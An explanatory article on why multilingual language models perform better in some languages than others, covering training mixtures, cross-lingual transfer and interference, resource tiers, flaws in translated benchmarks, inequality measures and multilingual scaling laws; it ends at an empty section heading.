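# Why Multilingual Language Models Work Better in Some Languages Than Others, and How Training Can Entrench the Gap

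## How one model learns many languages

A multilingual language model is a single model trained on text in many languages. Nearly all of today's large general-purpose models are multilingual. They usually work best in English and near their worst in languages with little text on the web. Researchers disagree about what causes this gap and whether training can make it reinforce itself.

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, tested models on 248 school maths problems in nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 96.8% of the original problems in English, 90.7% in Swahili and 46.8% in Twi, a language of Ghana. Qwen 3 32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, solved 89.1% in English and 5.6% in Twi. Because the arithmetic was the same in every language and the instructions asked the models to reason in English, a model's Twi score mostly reflects how well it reads a question in Twi. Maths tests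 barely measure how well a model writes Twi. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that multilingual maths and quiz benchmarks mainly measure reasoning and factual recall.

### Pretraining and the training mixture

A model learns most of what it can do in a language during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few bytes. Given a stretch of text, the model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next or, in some older designs, fill a gap. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct tokens become more probable. Nobody supplies a grammar or a dictionary.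 The model learns about Swahili word order, for example, because word order helps to predict Swahili text.

A model's training mixture is the share of its training text that comes from each language. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on 20 African languages, plus some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Their sources held 5.30 billion tokens of Afrikaans, 2.92 billion of Swahili, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana. They capped the languages with the most text at roughly a billion tokens each and repeated the text of those with less, so Yoruba ended up with 1.03 billion training tokens, almost as many as Afrikaans. This made the mixture look balanced, but the amounts of distinct text were still very unequal, because Yoruba's total came from repeating the same 258 million tokens, which adds no new facts or turns of phrase.

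### Why sharing parameters can help or hurt

Every language in the mixture adjusts the same parameters. Write L_A(θ) for the model's average prediction error in language A when its parameters have the values θ. Pretraining then tries to reduce a weighted sum,

w_A L_A(θ) + w_B L_B(θ) + w_C L_C(θ) + …

where the weights w are the shares in the mixture. The same θ appears in every term, so a change that suits one language also affects the others. For a small training step on text in language A, the error in language B changes by approximately

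−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

Here η is the step size, and each gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space in which that language's error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on A lowers the error in B, which is called cross-lingual transfer. If they point in opposing directions, training on A raises the error in B, which is called interference.

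Transfer is the reason a model can be useful in a language for which it has seen little text. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) pretrained a model, XLM-R, on 100 languages, then used labelled examples in English only to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. XLM-R averaged 80.9% accuracy across the test's 15 languages, including the 14 for which it had seen no labelled examples. Material that isn't in the target language can also help. When Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on their African-language text, it scored 10.7% on maths problems in African languages. It scored 14.7% when the training mixture also included about two billion tokens of Python code and mathematics lessons.

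Interference appears when many languages share a model of fixed size. Conneau and colleagues trained versions of one model on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Accuracy improved between 7 and 15 languages, especially in the low-resource languages, Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, it fell in every language tested, and average accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. According to the survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), languages with very different grammars interfere because they pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions, and performance suffers once the model lacks the capacity to keep the languages apart.

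Adding a language to the mixture affects the others differently depending on how similar the languages are, how much text each one has and how large the model is.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text or labelled data (examples with answers attached, such as questions paired with correct replies). *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives Swahili and Burmese as examples. It adds that the data that does exist for low-resource languages is often poor in quality and unrepresentative of how people use them.

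The most common scale for ranking languages by available data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts 2,485 languages into six classes, or resource tiers, by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each has. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

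| Tier | Data available in 2020 | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either kind | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
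| 4 | A great deal of text, less labelled data than tier 5 | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | A great deal of both | Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The scale is rough because it counts a dataset as one item whether it holds a thousand examples or a million, and the counts are six years old. Researchers still use it because it rates so many languages by the same measure. It doesn't predict scores very closely, though. Xu and colleagues class both Swahili and Twi as low-resource, in tiers 1 and 2, but GPT-5's scores in the two differ by almost 44 points.

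The amount of text available in a language does not reliably reflect how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers and had two million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which has about 18 million native speakers and had 5,500 articles. Among African languages, Yu and colleagues' corpus has about twenty times as much Afrikaans as Yoruba, although Yoruba has several times as many native speakers. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web page addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are underrepresented.

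Developers' effort also follows the number of speakers only loosely. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and datasets. This count reflects developers' effort but doesn't measure the models' quality. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models (with both on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million. Official status seems to matter a good deal. With few exceptions, the languages with the most models are official languages of states or international bodies, and schools, administrations and publishers produce text in them.

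### From mBERT to general-purpose models

The first widely used model of this kind was mBERT, which Google released in 2018. It had about 172 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. Facebook released XLM-R in 2019, with 550 million parameters. Its main advance was its training data. Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which gave them far more text in languages such as Burmese and Swahili. On the sentence-judging task, XLM-R beat XLM, its Wikipedia-trained predecessor, by 15.7 points in Swahili.

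Both models learned by filling gaps in text, and people mostly used them to classify or label sentences. Google's mT5, from 2020, covered 101 languages, could generate text, and came in sizes of up to 13 billion parameters. After that, developers trained general models on very large amounts of web text, which contains many languages, and began to treat multilingual ability as an ordinary feature rather than as a separate category of model.

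The best of these models have only a small gap between languages on some tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on a 42-language version of a standard knowledge exam. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%, so the choice of model still matters a good deal to Yoruba speakers. Stanford HAI also describes specialised models, some built for 10 to 20 low-resource languages in a region and others for just one, mostly in response to the weaknesses of the large general models.

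### What counts as a feedback loop

Some researchers suspect that training can entrench a model's weak languages. That claim needs a stricter definition than "the gap persists". In a feedback loop, three things happen in order:

1. The model is weak in a language.
2. Because of that weakness, some part of the training process uses the language less, or uses it worse.
3. The model therefore learns less from that language than it otherwise would, and stays weak.

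A fixed shortage of text helps cause the gap, but it doesn't create a feedback loop, because a model's weakness in a language doesn't make the shortage worse. In the corpus of Yu and colleagues, for example, Tswana had 92 million tokens, which were repeated to make 368 million in the final mixture. The sampling rule set that figure from the size of the corpus alone, so the model would have received the same text however well it handled Tswana.

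One way to tell a fixed shortage from a loop would be to improve a model's Tswana by some outside means and then let training continue. With a fixed shortage, the later training would use Tswana text as much and as well as before. In a loop, the improvement would lead the system to use more Tswana text or use it better, so the model's Tswana would improve further.

A feedback loop is possible only if something in training depends on how well the model already handles the language. *Pre-training via Paraphrasing* (2020) introduced MARGE, a model whose training has this property. MARGE learns by reconstructing a document from related documents, often in other languages, which are selected by a component called the relevance model. If the relevance model finds no good match for a document, that document goes unused until the system next recomputes its matches. A relevance model that works poorly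 in some language could therefore leave more of that language's documents unused, and so have less material to improve from. The paper calls the training "a chicken-and-egg problem", but it also reports that MARGE learns from a random starting point, so this kind of circular dependence doesn't necessarily stop a model from improving.

Weak performance in a language can also lead developers to improve it. A developer who sees bad Yoruba scores, for example, may collect more Yoruba text. Whether a given system has a self-reinforcing loop therefore depends on how the system and the people running it respond when a language is weak.

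Occhini and colleagues found that English gained up to 50,000 new models on Hugging Face in a single year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. They infer a broader "self-reinforcing cycle" in which languages that already have digital infrastructure attract more investment. This cycle would operate through the decisions of companies and funders, outside any one model's training. The counts fit such a cycle, but they could also arise if investors preferred rich markets every year, whatever the models can already do.

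### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the gap between languages. The first is that some languages have too little text, and a model of limited size can't serve all its languages equally well. The second is design choices, such as tokenizers that split text in some languages into many more pieces than in others. Shani and colleagues favour this explanation because gaps often shrink when researchers correct for those choices. The third is a feedback loop, in which a model's weakness in a language reduces the useful training it later gets in that language.

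All three can be partly true of the same language. Amharic has much less text than English. Each Amharic character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, while an English letter takes one, so a fixed number of bytes holds fewer Amharic characters. And a system that selects its own training documents could skip Amharic ones because it matches them badly. More text would ease the first problem but wouldn't change the encoding.

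## How far scores differ between languages, and how the gap is measured

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the gap between languages and its pattern across models by testing seven models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. The models had between 3.5 billion and 122 billion parameters and were all open-weight, so anyone can download them. Nine of the benchmarks tested knowledge and understanding, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The other six tested reasoning, such as school maths and common sense.

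### The gap between resource tiers

The table gives average scores out of 100 across all seven models, using the resource tiers of Joshi and colleagues.

| Resource tier | Understanding | Reasoning | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 54.2 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 69.6 |

These averages mix easier and harder tests, since few benchmarks cover every language. When the researchers rescaled the scores within each benchmark, the tiers stayed in the same order and every difference between two tiers was statistically significant. The top row may be the score for English alone, because an appendix describes English as the only tier-5 language in the analysis, although Joshi and colleagues put seven languages in that tier.

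The models were also weak in much the same languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues ranked the languages in each benchmark by each model's scores, then compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median across benchmarks was about 0.75, with a low of 0.31 on a test of cause and effect and a high of 0.91 on exam questions in Indian languages written in Latin letters. A pattern this stable could come from something the models share, such as the supply of text on the web, or from faults in the tests, which affect every model. It can't come from accidents in the training of one model.

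### What predicts a language's score

A language can look weak only because its tests were hard. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the scores together:

score = μ + τ_t + α_ℓ + u_m + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ_t, α_ℓ and u_m are adjustments for the test, the language and the language model, and ε is the remainder. The gap is measured by the standard deviation of α_ℓ, which is how far a language typically lies from the average after adjusting for the test and the model. It was 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. A language one standard deviation above the average would therefore score about 16 points higher on understanding, and 18 on reasoning, than a language one standard deviation below it.

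The researchers then added six facts about each language: its resource tier, its script, its language family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The unexplained standard deviation fell to 3.5 points on understanding and 2.1 on reasoning. The six facts account for an estimated 79% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between languages on understanding and 92% on reasoning. These estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 57% to 93% for understanding and 73% to 99% for reasoning.

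These percentages do not separate the effect of scarce text from the effect of design choices. Resource tier measures scarcity, but it is only one of the six facts and overlaps with the others. For example, a language's script affects how a tokenizer splits it, and is also correlated with how much text the language has on the web. The 79% and the 92% are for all six facts together, so either explanation could account for most of each figure.

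A further version of the statistical model added two measures for each language model in each language. One was fertility, the average number of tokens per word. The other was how closely the language model's middle-layer activity on sentences in that language resembles its activity on the same sentences in English. This similarity was the strongest predictor. An increase of one standard deviation went with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. Fertility had no clear average effect, but its effect on reasoning scores varied considerably between language models.

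Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by making models represent other languages more like English, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A model might do well in Hindi because it represents Hindi much as it does English, or it might do both because it has seen plenty of Hindi text. There is some sign of the second. When the researchers added similarity to English and fertility as predictors, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of resource tier on reasoning fell from 5.7 points to 3.7, which suggests that the predictors partly overlap.

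They also tested whether these features could predict scores. They trained a separate program without a given language's results on one benchmark, and it predicted those results with an average error of about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. However, the program still had that language's results on other benchmarks, and the researchers did not compare it with a simpler prediction, such as the average for the language's tier. The result is therefore weak evidence that scores can be predicted for a language with no test results.

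### Reducing many scores to one number

Researchers often summarise a model's scores across languages in a single figure. Four are common:

- The range is the highest score minus the lowest.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between two languages divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all scores are equal.
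- Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, is the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

Suppose a model scores 80, 70, 60 and 30 in four languages. Its mean is 60. Comparing each language with all four, itself included, gives 16 differences, which add up to 320 and average 20. Dividing that average by twice the mean, 120, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17. Sen welfare is then 60 × (1 − 0.17), or 50, the same as for a model that scores 50 in every language.

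| Measure | Scores of 80, 70, 60, 30 | 30 in every language |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 30 |
| Range | 50 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sen welfare | 50 | 30 |

The second model is perfectly equal by three of these measures, but switching to it would not benefit speakers of any of the four languages. Real models can also look more equal while scoring lower. On the understanding tests in *DEPART*, Sarvam-30B, a model built with Indian languages in mind, had a Gini coefficient of 0.110 and Aya-Expanse-32B had 0.112, which makes Sarvam-30B look very slightly more equal. But Sarvam-30B averaged 35.4 points, while Aya-Expanse-32B averaged 56.2. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a model that guesses in every language looks almost perfectly equal.

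The range has the same weakness. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, tested 11 models on questions of local knowledge in 31 languages. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 72B had the smallest range, at 8 points, but averaged only 2.5%. The range also depends on which languages a test includes. Adding a language can widen it but never narrow it, so it makes little sense to compare the range from an 11-language test with that from a 60-language test.

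Sen welfare combines average performance with equality between languages, so a model that is equally poor in every language does not score well. But the formula fixes how much average performance is worth giving up for equality, which is a judgement about fairness rather than a measurement.

### Comparing languages that took different tests

Averages can also mislead when the test datasets differ between languages. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reanalysed 1,364 published scores from 13 models and variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole ranked 10th of 53 languages by simple average, well ahead of Russian and Chinese. But it appeared in only one dataset, an easy one on which GPT-4 scored 99.6% in English.

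To correct for this, they estimated separate effects for language, test and model, much as in the formula above. They then calculated each language's "language potential", the score a typical model would get in that language on a typical test. Haitian Creole fell to 34th on this measure. Despite its name, language potential estimates how well existing models serve a language, not the highest score possible in it.

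Japanese came 49th after the correction, although it is one of the seven languages with the most data. The formula assumes that a test is equally hard in every language, so the ranking doesn't show whether models perform badly in Japanese or some of the tests are unusually hard in Japanese. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that too few studies publish separate scores for each language to estimate how a test's difficulty varies between languages.

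One proposed measure for models is the performance realisation ratio. It divides a model's score by the score expected of a typical model on the same test in the same language. If a typical model would get 60 on a Swahili test and the model being measured gets 66, its ratio is 1.1. A model's average ratio shows how strong it is, and the coefficient of variation of its ratios is meant to show how unevenly it performs across languages.

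GPT-4 had an average ratio of 1.07 and a variation of 0.23, compared with 1.04 and 0.19 for the much older mBERT and 0.98 and 0.18 for Google's mT5-Base. Higher average performance therefore doesn't always mean more equal performance, although TULRv6-XXL had both a higher average (1.35) and a lower variation (0.16) than GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat uneven because mBERT and mT5 had extra training on each task, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its instructions.

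A more basic problem with treating this variation as inequality between languages is that the ratio compares a model's score with the typical score in each language, and typical scores are already unequal. If a typical model scores 80 in English and 40 in Yoruba, a model with the same scores has a ratio of 1 in both languages and a variation of zero. The variation therefore reflects departures from the usual gap but not the size of that gap. Because the calculation pools languages and tests, a model that is merely better at some tasks than others also looks less fair.

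### Errors in translated tests

All these statistics depend on the test scores being valid. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, and a parallel benchmark has the same items in every language. Its scores should be comparable across languages, provided that translation doesn't change how clear or hard each item is.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that this condition failed badly in MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and only 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Two faults caused nearly all of it:

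1. The scoring program misread French numbers. French can write two thousand as 2.000, and the program took the dot for a decimal point. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points.
2. Some questions were mistranslated. In German, for example, a question about how many girls were not in the scouts had lost its "not", and "5 less" had become "5 times less". Corrected questions raised GPT-5's French score by a further 8.4 points.

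The English score also rose by 2 points, because some of the original questions were ambiguous. The remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. The scoring program had also failed to recognise Bengali numerals. After the corrections, the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%.

The method may slightly inflate strong models' scores, because Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. Some gaps remained on the corrected test, where OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Even a 17.6-point error is far smaller than the 50-point gap between GPT-5's English and Twi scores in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

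Machine translation makes such errors easy to produce in bulk. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied five English tests that DeepL, a translation service, had translated into 20 European languages. In one French item, "wrong" in a moral question had become *faux*, which means factually false. In a Danish one, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. Translation errors were associated with accuracy about 6 to 8 points lower, after controlling for whether the model could solve the English original and for faults already in the English.

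That estimate relies on language models to find the errors, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, only partly matched the errors that professional translators marked. Thellmann and colleagues also found that removing the estimated effect of the errors changed the models' absolute scores much more than their ranking. Translation errors may therefore matter little when choosing a model, but they matter a lot when measuring the gap between languages, because they lower the scores in translated languages without affecting the English score.

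### Cultural content and locally written tests

Even a perfectly translated exam can be a poor test of a model's ability in a language if its questions are about places where that language isn't spoken. The standard example is MMLU, an English exam covering 57 subjects, including US history and US law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators check 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and maths. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

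A model's Yoruba score on such a test partly measures how well it answers questions about the United States in Yoruba. That is a fair test of whether knowledge carries over from English, but weak evidence of whether the model can answer the questions Yoruba speakers are likely to ask. Singh and colleagues released a version in 42 languages that labels the culturally sensitive questions so that researchers can score them separately. Sixteen of those languages still relied on machine translation, so the test's quality varies by language.

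Reading tests largely avoid the problem, because they supply the information needed to answer. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) presents a test of 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 short passages, the same in 122 language variants, and concludes that the test poses "an equivalent challenge in all languages". Careful translation and checking make this claim more plausible than it would be for most tests, but the same passage may still be harder to read in some languages than in others.

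The alternative to translating a test is to collect questions written locally. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 questions in 44 languages from school, professional and licensing exams in 52 countries. Many countries test both their own history and world history, which allowed a fairly controlled comparison. In every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu, GPT-4o did worse on local history than on world history, a weakness that a translated test would have missed.

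Local exams aren't equally hard across languages. As Skorobogat and colleagues point out, if the German questions come from a driving test and the French ones from another subject, a difference in score may have nothing to do with the languages. Parallel tests are therefore better suited to comparing languages, though local exams show how useful a model is likely to be in a particular place.

For some languages, scores depend heavily on whether the test questions were written in that language or translated from English. Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write 500 questions in each language about locally relevant topics, and had the English questions translated into the other 30 languages. For individual models, the two kinds of question gave scores up to 22 points apart in the same language. Averaged over all languages, the difference was about 3 points at most, so neither kind was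 consistently easier. The ranking of models hardly changed.

But translated and locally written tests do not always rank models similarly. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compared translated MMLU with locally written tests for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed closely when the local test covered similar school subjects (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much less when it covered facts specific to Sweden (0.51). Once model size and Swedish reading ability were accounted for, translated MMLU scores did not significantly help predict how well models knew those facts. The format may be part of the reason, since the Swedish facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers.

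### Skills and languages that tests miss

Exam-style tests are a poor measure of how well a model writes, so Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages through other languages and back into English, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The best open-weight models scored above 88 out of 100 on routes through high-resource languages but below 50 on routes through low-resource ones. A translation is usually considered usable at 80 or above. The gap in writing may therefore be wider than exam scores suggest. The translation scores closely matched users' ratings of the same models, but that check covered only six models and seven widely used languages, so there is less evidence that the scores are reliable for low-resource languages.

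*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ only in one agreement error, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Before training to follow instructions, the largest model in each of six families scored an average of 97.9% in the languages with the most web text and 65.3% in those with the least. Guessing gives 50%, so the models were only modestly better than guessing in the second group. That group includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so it isn't typical of the low-resource languages people speak today.

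They also asked models directly which sentence was correct. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 22.8 points lower this way in the languages with the most text, but only 3.5 points lower in those with the least, where its score was already close to chance. Direct questions therefore made its gap between languages look about 19 points narrower, but only because the model was bad at answering such questions in any language. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the two methods gave almost the same gap.

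Even a limit on the length of answers can distort the comparison. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens to 512, its average score rose by 3.1 points, but its score rose by 17.2 in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In those languages the model tended to write an explanation first, and the shorter limit cut it off before it answered. A researcher who can't read Uzbek could easily mistake these cut-off responses for a lack of knowledge.

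Most languages have no test. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and *Belebele*, one of the broadest tests, covers 122 variants. The *DEPART* averages start at tier 1, so they leave out the 2,191 languages that Joshi and colleagues placed in tier 0. Making a test takes texts, translators and money, and the same resources tend to produce training data. Untested languages are probably worse served than tested ones, so the true gap is probably wider than any of these figures.

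## The view that scarce text and limited model size cause the gap

If scarce text and limited model size cause the gap, more text and larger models should close most of it. The shortage of text is large. MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages, holds 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili, or about 3,600 English tokens for every Swahili one (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, *ATLAS*, 2025).

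The view also has a well-tested formula behind it. In English, a model's prediction error L falls in a regular way as its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D increase:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text were, because language is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. If the same formula holds in every language, scarce text makes the last term large, and sharing a model's parameters among many languages has much the same effect as reducing N. Tokenizers and feedback loops would then explain little of the gap.

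### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues found that a model of fixed size lost accuracy when they trained it on more than 15 languages, an effect they called the "curse of multilinguality". To test whether limited capacity was the cause, they widened the model's layers from 768 units to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still did worse. They attributed this to its vocabulary, which still had 150,000 tokens but was split among many more languages.

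"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" also provides some of the cleanest early evidence that the amount of text matters. It compares single-language models trained on Wikipedia with ones trained on the much larger Common Crawl, using the sentence-judging task. With Common Crawl, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.8% in Swahili and from 57.3% to 65.1% in Urdu, but by only 2.2 points in English. The Swahili and Urdu models trained on Wikipedia did about as well as models with no pretraining. Because each model was trained on only one language, interference between languages can't explain the gains, though the two sources also differ in style and subject matter.

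Four years later, Chang, Arnett and colleagues measured the trade-off across 252 languages by training more than 10,000 small models (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023). For each language, they first trained models on that language alone, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens where that much existed. They then added text from ten other languages and estimated how much text in the original language would have produced the same performance.

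For languages with 1 million tokens of text, the most helpful addition was 100 million tokens from ten similar languages. In the largest models, this improved performance only about as much as 33% more text in the language itself, or roughly 330,000 tokens. Text from dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more. The benefit depended mostly on similar grammar, which accounted for 24% of the variation in performance. Including geographical closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26%.

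For languages with 1 billion tokens of text, adding another billion tokens from other languages hurt performance about as much as deleting 63% of their own text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. The loss was smaller in larger models, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the largest models had only about 45 million parameters, less than a tenth of XLM-R's 550 million, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

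### The ATLAS scaling law

Longpre and colleagues extended this work to much larger models. They ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and measured prediction error in 48 languages. Their main idea was to replace D, the plain count of training tokens, with an estimate of how much useful text a model has seen for a given target language:

D_eff = S(D_t; U_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i; U_i) + τ_other S(D_other; U_other)

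The first term is text in the target language t. The sum covers the three languages that appear most often alongside it in training, and the last term covers all the rest. Each τ is a transfer weight, so if τ is 0.1 for a language, ten tokens in that language are worth one in the target language.

The function S discounts repetition. D is the number of tokens the model reads, repeats included, and U is the number of distinct tokens available:

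S(D; U) = D, if D ≤ U

S(D; U) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

Every token counts in full on the first reading, but each further pass over the same text adds less, and the total can never exceed U(1 + 1/λ). Yu and colleagues, for example, repeated 258 million distinct tokens of Yoruba text to reach 1.03 billion. If λ were 0.5, an illustrative value, those four passes would count as about 660 million fresh tokens, and further repetition could never raise the total above 774 million.

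The formula predicts error much better than its predecessors. Longpre and colleagues fitted it without their largest models, then predicted those models' errors. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. Their formula scored 0.89, while the older formulas scored below zero. On language combinations left out of the fitting, it scored 0.82 with separate weights for the three main companion languages and 0.66 without them. A language's performance therefore depends on which other languages are in the mixture as well as the total amount of text.

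Results from Longpre and colleagues support the scarcity explanation fairly well. When they trained models on one language at a time, the curves relating error to computing effort were nearly parallel for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The Hindi and Swahili curves flattened once the new text ran out and training began repeating the old. The languages matched only roughly, though. The fitted exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as text is added, was 0.26 for Swahili, 0.41 for English and 0.64 for French.

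### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages, with half the tokens from each. Let d be 42 billion tokens, the amount read by a model trained only on the target language, and let d_bi be the number of tokens that the two-language model needs to reach the same error. The score is

(2d − d_bi) / d

A score of zero means the two-language model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means the model needed less target-language text.

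Most scores were negative. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. By the formula, the two-language model would need about 94 billion tokens in the first case and 100 billion in the second. A shared language family also helped, but less than a shared script. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script matters because it lets languages share pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

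French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11). Languages interfered with each other less in larger models, and the scores of badly matched pairs moved towards zero as model size grew.

The full matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations, but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 to 90 of them directly. They estimated the others with a statistical model, based on how a multilingual model performed in the other languages after extra training in one. The estimates were accurate on measured pairs held back for testing (R² of 0.85), but those pairs came from ten widely used languages, including English, Chinese and Hindi. The reported strong interference between Urdu or Pashto and every other language is therefore an extrapolation from languages with far more text.

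### What it costs to add languages

Longpre and colleagues also turned the curse of multilinguality into a formula. They trained models on between 4 and 50 languages and fitted

L = L_∞ + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/D_t^β

where K is the number of languages, D_t is the number of tokens in each and L_∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. The positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it learns from the others. With four times as many languages, the capacity term rises by about 16% and the text term falls by about 5%, if model size and text per language stay the same.

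A developer who wants to add languages without making any of them worse can compensate with a larger model and more text in total. If the original model had an efficient balance of size and text, the cheapest solution is to bring each term back to its old value. For the capacity term, going from K to rK languages requires

A(rK)^φ / N'^α = AK^φ / N^α, and so N'/N = r^(φ/α)

Applying the same step to the text term multiplies text per language by r^(ψ/β) and total text by r^(1 + ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues calculate that supporting four times as many languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language then needs about 32% less text than before (2.74 / 4 = 0.685). The table applies these ratios to an invented starting point.

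| | Original model | Four times the languages |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 40 |
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Total tokens | 100 billion | 274 billion |
| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 6.85 billion |
| Training compute | 1 | about 3.8 |

These numbers suggest that the curse of multilinguality is mild. Compute grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, so training one model on 40 languages takes slightly less compute than training four separate models on 10 languages each. If this held for every language, a larger budget would largely solve the capacity problem.

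But the calculation assumes that the model sees the same amount of text in every language, which is not true of real training mixtures. Longpre and colleagues sampled the languages evenly in these experiments, regardless of how much text each had, and left the effect of repetition out of this formula. Hindi's 7.9 billion distinct tokens would just cover the 6.85 billion in the table. Swahili's 770 million would need about nine passes, and the model would learn much less from the later passes than from new text. Even UniMax, a mixture designed to spread tokens widely, gives English 5%, Swahili 0.72% and Yoruba 0.06%. The 32% saving is therefore least reliable for the languages with the least text.

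### Interference where text is scarce

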